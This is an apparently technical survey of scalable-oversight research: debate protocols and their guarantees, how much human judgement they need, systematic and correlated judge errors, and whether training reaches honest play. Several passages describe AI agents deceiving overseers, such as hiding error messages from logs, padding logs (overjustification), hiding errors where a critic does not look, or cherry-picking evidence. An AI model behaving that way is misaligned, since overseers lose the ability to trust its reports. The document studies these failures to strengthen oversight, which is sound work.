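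The second guarantee doesn't depend on stability. If Alice makes an unstable argument, Bob can give low probabilities to her sub-claims, so she may earn nothing even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice is an average over many questions, so she could still win a particular debate with a false claim. It is also only a Stackelberg guarantee, so Bob may need a different reply if Alice changes how she cheats.

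The proof shows that a good reply exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. It starts with arbitrary probabilities for Bob and checks whether any test built from Alice's own abilities can tell them apart from the true answers. If one can, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove the difference, and after a limited number of adjustments no such test is left. Nobody could carry out this procedure on hard questions, because each adjustment uses the true answers. Training would have to find Bob's probabilities in some other way. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), training small language models with a version of the protocol did not lead to truthful reasoning.

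The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2²ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about a million for ten sub-claims and more than 10⁵⁹ for 99. The theorem is therefore useful only if Alice splits each claim into a few sub-claims, but an argument from published evidence may rest on dozens of papers.

### Picking sub-claims at random

Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit for ρ. Alice states her answer, and each round then has three steps:

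1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each one is true. Her answers must combine to give the answer she already gave for the current claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

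After d rounds, a person answers the question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches theirs.

Suppose an AI agent has written a social science study, and Alice has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. The judge would accept the assumption if most of the correct papers in the field supported it. Alice lists 99 papers and says that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If a majority does not support it, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about a quarter, of picking a false claim.

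If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim would make her conclusion wrong. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can point out that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses without anyone checking a paper.

### Fractional block sensitivity

To apply this to rules other than majority votes, Li and colleagues use *fractional block sensitivity*. Call a set B of sub-claims sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims would change the conclusion. Each sensitive set gets a weight w_B of at least zero. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the largest total weight possible when no sub-claim belongs to sets with a combined weight above 1:

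ρ = max Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

If every weight had to be 0 or 1, ρ would be the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive sets in the argument. In the example with 66 supporting papers, every set of 17 is sensitive. Three such sets fit, with 15 papers left over. Fractional weights allow overlapping sets, so no papers are left over and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

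This is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the limits on it are sums of the variables multiplied by constants. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight tᵢ of at least zero to each sub-claim:

ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive set B.

Bob uses these weights to choose which sub-claim to check. He picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, where ρ is the total weight of all the sub-claims. Every set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Each of the 66 supporting papers has a weight of 1/17, and the other 33 papers have a weight of zero because errors about them can't help Alice. *All Classical Adversary Methods are Equivalent for Total Functions* (2017), a paper about how many inputs an algorithm has to read, calls such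 a set of weights a fractional certificate.

The rule has to be simple enough for Bob to find the weights without listing every sensitive set, because a complicated rule can have as many as 2ᑫ of them. For a majority vote, he can work out the weights by hand.

Like the Lipschitz constant, ρ can be low even when a single error would overturn the conclusion. If a review depends entirely on one landmark study, ρ is 1, because Bob gives all the weight to that study and always checks it. A judge who checked entries uniformly at random, as in the single-prover protocol from *How to Avoid Debate*, would probably miss an error in that study.

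### Why a lie gets caught

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's first answer is false, she loses the debate with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. They show this by tracing the lie down from one level to the next.

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false, and let B be the set of sub-claims she has answered incorrectly. B can't be empty, because correct answers would combine to give the correct conclusion, and hers is false. If someone reversed her answers to the sub-claims in B, all her answers would be correct and the conclusion would change. So B is a sensitive set, and its weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, so

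P(Bob picks a sub-claim in B) = (sum of tᵢ over B) / (sum of all tᵢ) ≥ 1/ρ.

If he does, the debate continues with another false answer, and the same reasoning applies. The chance that he stays on a false answer through all d levels is at least (1/ρ)ᵈ. If this happens, the person's answer differs from Alice's, and she loses.

Bob never has to judge whether a sub-claim is true. An obfuscated argument gives Alice no advantage, because Bob would pick the same way even if he could see the flaw.

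In the example with 66 papers, ρ is about 4. If the argument has three levels and ρ is 4 at each of them, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. To catch it with 99% probability, the judge needs 293 debates, because (63/64)²⁹³ is just under 0.01. Each debate ends with one human judgement, so this takes 293 judgements, while checking every final claim would take 99³ = 970,299. At ten minutes per judgement, the debates would take 49 hours and checking every claim would take about 80 years of full-time work.

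The saving depends heavily on the shape of the argument. The figures below are for three levels of 99 sub-claims, with the same shape at each level.

| Alice's argument at each level | False sub-claims needed to overturn it | ρ | Debates for a 99% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2 | 34 |
| 66 true, and a majority is enough | 17 | 4 | 293 |
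| 55 true, and a majority is enough | 6 | 9.2 | about 3,500 |
| 50 true, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | about 4.5 million |

In the last row, the debates take more than four times as many judgements as checking everything. Developers choose the limit on ρ. A higher limit lets honest debaters use more delicate arguments but requires more debates to catch liars.

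Even stable arguments can require many debates when they are deep. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, the chance of catching a lie in one debate could be as low as one in a million. At that rate, it would take almost five million debates to have a 99% chance of catching the lie, though that is still far less work than searching 99¹⁰ final claims.

### Improvements over prover-estimator debate

The new guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one in prover-estimator debate holds on average. In the earlier paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Honesty is now also a dominant strategy for both sides. Bob can pick sub-claims by the same rule however Alice cheats. An honest Alice wins every debate if she has a stable decomposition and answers everything correctly.

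Alice may struggle to meet that last condition. Suppose she is honest, but 1% of her debates end on a question she got wrong. If the judge rejects her answer after a single loss, she has about a 95% chance of being rejected over 293 debates. The judge could instead look at how often she loses, but a liar might lose only 1 debate in 64, or 1.6%, and telling 1.6% from 1% takes thousands of debates. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that an honest Alice makes no mistakes.

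The rule for combining sub-claims also has to be right. Alice could list 99 papers that support her and leave out 200 that don't. Every sub-claim would be true, and Bob would find nothing wrong by checking papers from the list. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily check whether the sub-claims settle the main claim, and Alice loses if the check fails. For a list of papers, somebody would have to confirm that it covers the field, because an agent that cherry-picks its results would have the same reason to cherry-pick its evidence.

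### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the cost of their protocol is close to the lowest possible. Suppose the final questions are all different and ρ is at least some fixed number at every split. A checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

answers from the human-judgement oracle. With ρ = 4, three levels and 99% reliability, that is 63 answers. The protocol uses 293, so a better one could cut the cost by less than a factor of five. The earlier limit of 900 verdicts out of 1,000 is a special case of this formula.

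To see why, consider how often a checker looks at each final question when the claim is true. The weights w_B from the first linear program imply that, however the checker divides its attention over one level of sub-claims, some sensitive set gets at most 1/ρ of it. Each sub-claim in that set has its own sensitive set one level down, which gets at most 1/ρ of the attention given to that sub-claim, and so on. After d levels, this gives a set of final questions that gets at most 1/ρᵈ of the checker's attention. If the human answers to exactly those questions were different, the claim would be false, but a checker that asks m questions would notice with probability at most m/ρᵈ.

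The limit applies to the total number of answers that Bob and the judge use, whatever messages they exchange with Alice. Doubly-efficient debate asks a person only one question, but it is still subject to the limit because Bob's predictions of the human answers also count. The limit is specific to a particular argument, so Alice may be able to avoid it by finding a more stable argument for the same claim.

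To do better on the same argument, a protocol needs something that the model leaves out. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE would carry over to people, since someone would essentially have to read the code that implements human judgement. But partial knowledge of how people judge might help. For example, the protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* for low-degree polynomials, where the oracle's answers follow a known pattern, needs only one query, far fewer than ρᵈ. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the bound allows the answers to be changed arbitrarily.

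Li and colleagues also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Their protocol doesn't use this ability, even when Bob could spot the false sub-claim immediately.

### Which arguments are stable

Arguments that draw on many separate pieces of evidence are the most promising. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that scientific meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, typically include a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers drop one study at a time and see how much the conclusion changes. Li and colleagues say people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements at every step and would fail if one of them were wrong.

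Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give an example from software. Bugs are hard to find by reading code, but a reviewer can often guess where they are likely and ask for tests there. Alice can supply enough tests to show that the code probably behaves as intended, even if Bob doubts any one of them. This supports a claim that the code usually works, but not a claim that it has no bugs, which would require every part to be right.

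Long proofs have the same problem. If a proof has 1,024 steps and all of them must be correct, ρ is 1,024. Grouping the steps doesn't help. If Alice repeatedly splits the proof in half, ρ is only 2 at each level, but multiplying across the ten levels gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This hardly matters for formal proofs, since a computer can check every step, but it does matter for long chains of informal reasoning, which only people or AI systems can judge.

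These protocols remain practical when an argument has a few essential steps. Suppose an argument has three parts that must all hold, and each part rests on a majority of 99 papers, 66 of which support it. One debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, so 53 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability. Checking every paper for all three parts would take 297 judgements.

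Alice can sometimes make an unstable argument stable by finding more evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, a technique that von Neumann used in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Independent pieces of evidence are unlikely to be wrong together, but the protocol can't check that they are independent. Twenty papers that all use the same faulty survey may look like twenty pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. The majority could then be wrong and the protocol would reward Alice for agreeing with it, so the problem affects safety as well as usefulness.

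Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had never doubted that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and she doesn't think the protocol does this for the examples in her original post.

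Barnes illustrates the difference with two arguments about prime numbers. The claim that a number has no factor in any of a million ranges is obfuscated, because neither debater would know which range to search. The mathematics behind a fast primality test may be just as long and fragile when written out for a layperson, but debaters who understand it can quickly tell whether a proposed step is correct. If one of them changed a step, the other would know where to look. Barnes would like a protocol that can tell these cases apart. Li and colleagues suggest using what Bob knows, which is a similar idea, but their own protocol rejects both arguments as too sensitive.

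Barnes's objection affects how many questions the theorems cover, not whether they hold, because they explicitly assume that an honest Alice has a stable argument. She thinks it is easy to find things that a model could know but could not support with a compact and stable argument. Her example, from Christiano, is a model that learns to translate without supervision, but she also says such cases may be rare. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

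Nobody has measured how often stable arguments exist for the questions that developers care about. Irving wrote in the same discussion that scalable oversight experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he hoped for more debates between people and for datasets designed to produce such arguments. Jacob Pfau of UK AISI suggested asking whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

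## How much human judgement is needed and how wrong it may be

Every protocol so far ends with a judge who reads part of a transcript and answers a question, and most of the theorems assume that the answer is correct. Expert time is expensive, so developers need to know how much a judge has to read. They also need to know how many mistakes the judge can make before the protocol fails.

### How few bits a judge has to read

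In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (single zeros and ones) that a judge must read for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. This count includes bits from both the input and the transcript. The transcript can be any length, and both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Suppose a circuit of s gates computes the answer to a question. Each gate combines two bits into one, for example by giving 1 only if both inputs are 1. As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes down every step, here the output of each gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. If Alice's list contradicts her claim, he names the last gate. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, which takes log₂(s) bits, and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take three more, for a total of log₂(s)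 + 3. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits of a transcript of more than a million, and for a billion gates, 33 bits.

The same trick shortens other debates. At the end, Alice writes out the judge's own calculation and Bob points to one wrong step in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for an input of n bits, some multiple of log n is enough for everything that debate can efficiently decide:

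PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

Here DQC(f) is the debate query complexity of the problem f, and "/poly" means that the judge may also use a crib sheet of polynomial length that depends only on n.

A judge answering a question that depends on the whole of a million-bit input needs to read at least about 20 bits. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, has fewer than 2ᵏ places they could ever look, so k must be about 20 for every input bit to be within reach. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 queries are enough, but the actual number depends on how long the judge's calculation is. If it takes n² gates for an n-bit input, the formula gives 43 bits, and if it takes n³ gates, it gives 63. Letting the judge toss coins lowers the minimum by at most about three bits.

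The judge's task can be hard even when it involves few bits. It is easy in the example with a million gates, because 20 of the 23 bits are an address and the judge only has to compare the other three with a rule that everyone knows. But a question for the human-judgement oracle counts as a single step, however hard it is to answer. "Does this trial have a clear flaw?" and "Is this plan for the power grid safe?" both have one-bit answers, but the first might take an expert ten minutes and the second might take a team of engineers months. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how human judgements and debaters with limited computing power would change the count.

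Even a judge who reads very little has to read it correctly, because one mistake can reverse the verdict. If the judge misreads each bit 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 23 bits is 21%.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

Repetition reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as a misconception that most people share. If people answer a question correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 people is right about 99% of the time. But if four out of five people share a misconception, such as reading a p-value of 0.03 as a 97% chance that an effect is real, a majority of 11 is wrong about 99% of the time, and a majority of a larger group would be wrong even more often.

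Training can make a low rate of systematic error in human judgement much more harmful. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation concentrates AI agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A reviewer who is wrong about one question in a hundred may end up seeing mostly questions of that kind.

Irving proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AISI, 2025). He assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and rewrite the human answers to them however he likes.

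If Alice's claim is false, Bob can use his rewrites to correct exactly the answers that people get wrong. When her claim is true, she has to win however Bob uses his rewrites. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives any ε-fraction of errors.

Suppose the claim made by Bob's opponent depends on a majority of 1,000 equally common judgements, and ε is 5%. If people answer yes to 600 of them, Bob can change 50 and she still has 550. If they answer yes to only 530, he can leave her with 480 and she loses, even if all 530 answers were right. The rule protects against systematic errors, but as a result a correct claim can lose when its majority is narrow.

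Bob can't list every question he would reject, so the proposal freezes a copy of him, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate reaches a question for a human, Cliff says whether to reject it, and he forgets each question before he sees the next. The judge also tries him on random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal before he knows where the debate will go.

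The proposal also has to say which questions the fraction ε refers to. One option is the questions people normally encounter. But trained debaters may ask unusual questions, and most of those could fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. The other option is the questions that trained debaters ask. Developers can observe these, but would then have to assume that people are mostly right about them, which is harder to believe.

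A commenter pointed out that when the questions cover a broad range, all those relevant to one narrow topic may make up less than ε of the total. Bob could then rewrite every answer about, say, caffeine and learning, and Alice could never win a debate about that topic.

Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no known right answers to compare with. The reply was that developers could either have larger teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of the questions, or raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little. The second option doesn't measure human error, so people could still be wrong more often than the chosen ε allows, in which case the guarantee would not apply.

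### Judges who see only part of the work

People can also make systematic errors because they don't see everything an AI system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled RLHF with an evaluator who sees only a log of the agent's work. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened, estimates how good it was, and tends to prefer the log with the higher estimate. In symbols, if V(o) is the estimated value after seeing log o, the probability of preferring o to o′ is

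1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. Training on these choices produces an agent that maximises how good its work looks.

In one example, an agent has to install graphics software and can stop error messages from reaching the log. To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. The installation works half the time. When the log shows nothing, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent didn't try.

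| What the agent does | Average real value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |
| Tries and logs any errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries and hides any errors | 2 | 4.7 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors. This incentive would disappear only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent looks better than the best policy because it makes the evaluator overestimate its work by more on average.

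Lang and colleagues call the opposite failure *overjustification*. The agent reduces how much the evaluator underestimates its work, but does worse work in the process. In their second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. A suspicious evaluator takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, so the agent learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

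Lang and colleagues prove that if the log depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious may only replace hidden errors with pointless documentation. The problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the agent behaves in general and reasoned perfectly, because they would then know what it means when the log shows nothing. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

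### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If developers knew how evaluators interpret each log, they could try to correct for those interpretations. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the installation examples. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three of the four versions, though one of those three was by luck.

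The correction can fail even with a perfect model of the evaluator and unlimited feedback. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the learner can infer only an average of how much the evaluator values the two cases. It could wrongly conclude that success with error messages switched off is extremely valuable.

Describing a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is also unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests describing them in terms of features instead. One example in the paper is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they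 can conclude that the evaluator likes grasping and reward the hand for actually doing it.

In this model, the rating is the sum of bᵢ × rᵢ over all features, where bᵢ is how strongly the evaluator believes feature i is present and rᵢ is how much they like it. Developers who know every bᵢ can try to solve for the rᵢ. Suppose the features are that a program works and that it is easy to read. If every program looks either good in both respects or bad in both, developers can learn only r₁ + r₂ from the ratings. Adding one program that looks readable but broken lets them work out r₁ and r₂ separately. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

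Developers can use a richer list of features than the evaluator's if they can translate it into the evaluator's features by taking weighted sums. Lang and Forré propose looking for such a list inside large AI models, but they have not tested this. Even if the approach works and developers learn that the evaluator likes grasping, they still need a way to detect whether the hand really grasped the ball. Detection could be the hardest part when the feature is "this proof is correct".

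### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use AI models as judges because they are cheap. Using a second model to guard against the first one's mistakes works only if the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A judge that shares a model's mistake marks the wrong answer as right, and the paper found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves.

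In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, and a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes.

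Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out what this does to a second opinion. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%, so the second model catches only about half of the first one's mistakes instead of four fifths.

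Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the rate rose slightly. They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

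Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72, each must be wrong about one of the claims. This check misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Such cases are a bigger problem in practice, because a model trained to be consistent will rarely contradict itself.

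In these tests, the models judged fixed claims separately, and neither had a reason to look for flaws in the other's answer. Debate gives the opponent a reason to look, but this helps only if the opponent can recognise the mistake. If Alice, Bob and the judge are all copies of one model, they may share a misconception that none of them questions. Prover-estimator debate needs Alice and Bob to have similar abilities, so developers can't make the debaters as different as possible. They could more easily choose a different kind of judge, or have people answer some of the questions.

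### How many checks one person needs

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for mistakes by a person checking a single model's claim. Suppose the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker, and checks randomly chosen requirements against the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

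Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest probability that the organiser performs a check correctly. In the worst case, a wrongly performed check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

If every round has the same q and c, the chance that a false claim passes n rounds is at most this number to the power n. The organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, where a is the lowest probability that the model gives an adequate answer. Extra rounds lower both bounds, so a review can be too short to rule out false claims or too long to accept true ones reliably.

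For a schedule with 100 requirements and one conflict, a random check misses the conflict 99% of the time. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, 332 random checks have to pass before the chance of accepting a bad schedule is below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would take less time. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule after the random checks is practically zero, and it is still below 5% if the organiser performs 99% of checks correctly.

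Random checks are much more useful when each one is likely to expose an error. To check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, you can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. In a worked example with assumed figures for human reliability, five such checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, while a correct one passes at least 91% of the time. Doing the whole multiplication by hand with the same total effort leaves a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product, because people make mistakes in long calculations.

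These guarantees require a fixed claim that is definitely true or false. The bounds q and c must also hold for anything the model outputs, including accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. Nobody has measured c for people under those conditions.

In simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 without using the prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones, counting only cases where Sonnet never changed its answer. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its acceptance gave no reason to trust an answer.

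### When a system should ask for help

If people can check only a small part of an AI system's work, someone has to decide which part. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets the AI help decide. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the person chooses at the same time whether to trust it or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the AI asks and the person oversees.

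The main theorem gives conditions under which the AI can switch from asking to acting alone at some step without making the person worse off, provided the switch benefits the AI. The interaction must be a *Markov potential game*, meaning that a single function shared by both players changes by the same amount as a player's expected reward whenever that player changes strategy. The person must also gain nothing from being asked more often, apart from what this function already includes.

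The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. But the theorem is then true by definition, because anything that benefits one player benefits the other equally. If their rewards differ by private amounts of up to κ per step, the person could lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, that is 40, almost as much as the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in one of the paper's experiments.

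In that experiment, an agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal. It could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the pair reached the goal without touching lava, with interventions at 28% of steps. In a second experiment, two 30-billion-parameter language models played the AI and the human in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On average, the AI learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones.

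In both experiments, the researchers marked in advance which actions were dangerous. This makes sense for lava or a smart lock, where the main difficulty is knowing when to look. If a person can't tell that an action is dangerous even after looking, as with a subtly flawed safety plan, the AI receives no penalty for it and has no reason to learn to ask.

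## Whether training reaches the honest strategy

When OpenAI announced debate in 2018, it hoped that two AI systems, "properly trained" by playing against themselves, would behave well on questions far beyond their human judge. Most theorems about debate assume that the debaters already play well, but training only shifts a model towards whatever has recently earned a reward. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a winning strategy can exist even if a learner can't find it.

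### What each kind of equilibrium asks of training

Suppose an AI agent writes social science studies and a critic checks them. An honest study earns the agent 0.6 on average, because honest results are often dull. A study with a hidden error earns 1 if the critic misses the error and 0 if the critic finds it. The critic earns 1 minus the agent's reward. The table gives the agent's reward.

| Agent's strategy | Critic checks the data | Critic checks the code | Critic checks both |
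|---|---|---|---|
| Honest study | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Error hidden in the data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Error hidden in the code | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the critic has time to check both, doing so is a dominant strategy, which makes training easy. The critic can try each option many times and keep the one with the best average, because the right choice stays the same while the agent changes. Once the critic always checks both, the agent learns that only honesty is rewarded. However, every option earns the critic 0.4 against an honest agent, so a critic that meets only honest studies has no incentive to keep checking both.

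If the critic has time for only one check, it has no dominant strategy, but honesty is still a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the agent commits to a strategy first and the critic then learns the best reply. The agent gets nothing if it always hides errors in the same place and 0.5 if it switches between the two places at random, so it should commit to honesty.

This works only if the critic finds its reply before the agent changes again, but self-play usually trains both sides at once. Suppose each side switches to the best reply to the other's last move. The agent hides its error in the code when the critic checks the data, then moves it back to the data when the critic checks the code. The agent never tries honesty, because hiding the error in whichever place the critic last left unchecked always earns 1 against that check. If the critic instead chose between data and code with equal probability,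 each way of cheating would earn 0.5 on average, and honesty would be the better choice.

On this count, the protocol by Li and colleagues, in which honesty is a dominant strategy, should be easier to train than prover-estimator debate, which has only a Stackelberg guarantee.

### Learning a game with too many moves to list

In a real debate, every possible text is a move. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen et al., 2023) models debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs, in which each player has N possible messages. If a message has 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

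They measure learning by *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned over T rounds by sending the single best message every time. If u(x, y) is the player's reward for message x against message y, then

regret = max over k of Σₜ u(k, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ).

When both players' regret per round shrinks to zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

Standard methods keep a score for every message, which is impossible with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Chen and colleagues therefore give each player an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. The oracle stands in for a capable AI system, not for human judgement. They cite an earlier theorem that an exact oracle isn't enough, because an efficient player's regret can still grow with √N. But if the oracle adds random noise to the scores before it picks the best message, the expected regret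 is at most of order √(T ln N), because the noise stops the player from being predictable, as the critic's coin toss does. With 1,000-bit messages, ln N is about 693, so reducing the average regret to 0.05 takes roughly 277,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

No known training method provides such an oracle for debates in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning looks for a somewhat better reply than the last one and can stop improving before it reaches the best one. Chen and colleagues also added noise to debates between GPT-3.5 models on 100 reading questions, without training the models. The judge did better, but the improvement was only just significant (p = 0.045) for the best of three kinds of noise.

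### Learning what convinces the judge

Chen and colleagues take the payoffs as fixed and don't ask whether the equilibrium answer is correct. In the model by Lechner and colleagues, the debaters don't know how the judge reacts to arguments and have to learn it from the verdicts. Each round has four steps:

1. The environment poses a yes-or-no question x.
2. One debater, the Proposer, gives an answer.
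3. The Proposer and its opponent, the Responder, take turns making n arguments each.
4. The judge announces which answer the debate supports.

A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's answer is wrong. Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer, so they can make mistakes without noticing.

The judge is a function v, and h(x) is the correct answer to question x. The judge *validates* h if, for every x, exactly one answer y satisfies

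∃p₁ ∀r₁ … ∃pₙ ∀rₙ v(x, p₁, r₁, …, pₙ, rₙ) = y,

and that answer is h(x). Here the p's are the Proposer's arguments and the r's are the Responder's. A Proposer who knew the judge could therefore always force the correct verdict. The debaters know only a set V of possible judges that includes the real one.

Lechner and colleagues first suppose that the debaters cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. Imagine a tree of possible runs, in which the branches are the debaters' choices and the nodes are the verdicts and new questions that follow. The *debate learning dimension* of V is

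DLdim(V, n) = max over trees of [min over paths q of (max over h of m(h, q))],

where h ranges over the answers still possible after path q, and m(h, q) counts the mistakes on that path if h is correct. The main theorem says that this is exactly the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee, if they don't choose at random. If it is infinite, they can't guarantee any limit. The theorem concerns how much the verdicts reveal. It ignores computing time, and the strategy in the proof compares every possible future debate.

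### A Proposer that never finds out it is wrong

Lechner and colleagues then turn to debaters that oppose each other. In one example, the same question comes up every round, and the Proposer can use one of two arguments. The debaters don't know the correct answer or which argument is good. The table shows the judge's verdict.

| Proposer's argument | Responder argues for yes | Responder argues for no |
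|---|---|---|
| Good | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Bad | Yes | No |

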